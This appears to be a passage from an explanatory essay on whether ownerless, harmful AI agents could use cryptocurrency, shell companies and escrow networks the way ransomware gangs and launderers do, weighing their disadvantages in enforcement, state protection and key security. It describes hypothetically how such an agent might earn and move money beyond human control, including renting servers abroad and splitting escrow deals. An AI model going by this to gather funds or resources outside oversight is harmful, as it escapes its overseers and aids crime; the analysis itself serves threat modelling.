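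For large purchases, shell companies are more useful to criminals than cryptocurrency addresses. Unlike an address, a company can own a house, sign a lease and receive rent, and its owner can stay hidden if the country keeps poor records of company ownership. A criminal who wants to turn $5 million of bitcoin into a house usually needs a broker to exchange the coins and a company to hold the title.

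### What carries over to an AI agent

Marino and Juels argue that the features that attracted launderers and scammers to cryptocurrency will probably appeal to harmful AI agents too. Ransomware supports this argument better than the $154 billion total does, because most of that total went to sanctioned entities that have companies, trading partners and often government backing. A ransomware gang needs a way to receive money from strangers without a bank, as an ownerless agent would.

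An agent would also have fewer alternatives than a human criminal. It can't pick up a bag of cash or visit a bank branch. It might fill in the forms to start a shell company, but it would have to name a person as director and often as owner. A human gang that lost access to cryptocurrency could go back to vouchers and couriers, while an agent on its own might have no income. Cryptocurrency can therefore be worth more to an agent than to a person, even if the agent uses it less well.

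Nobody can threaten an agent with a beating to get its key, as they could a person, but a dishonest host may be able to extract the key.

The larger difference is that some governments protect human criminals but would have no particular reason to protect an ownerless agent. Many ransomware gangs work from countries that don't extradite them, and North Korea's hackers work for the state. An agent could rent a server in such a country, but the government there could seize the server for its own use or hand it over as a concession in a dispute with another country.

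Criminals also rely on people they know. Suppose a gang sends a broker $50,000 in USDT and expects cash in return. If the broker keeps the money, the gang can warn its contacts or send someone to collect it. An AI agent could post a complaint, but it has no associates to enforce the debt, and it can't sue without a legal person to bring the case.

Escrow services, which hold one side's payment until the other side delivers, offer a partial substitute. TRM Labs estimates that the cryptocurrency volume of Chinese-language escrow and underground banking networks grew from about $123 million in 2020 to over $103 billion in 2025. Many criminals evidently find such services good enough, and an agent that can write convincing messages could probably use them too. The operator can still steal the deposits. An agent could limit its losses by dealing in small amounts, such as $500 at a time, but a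 patient operator could honor many small deals and then steal the first large deposit.
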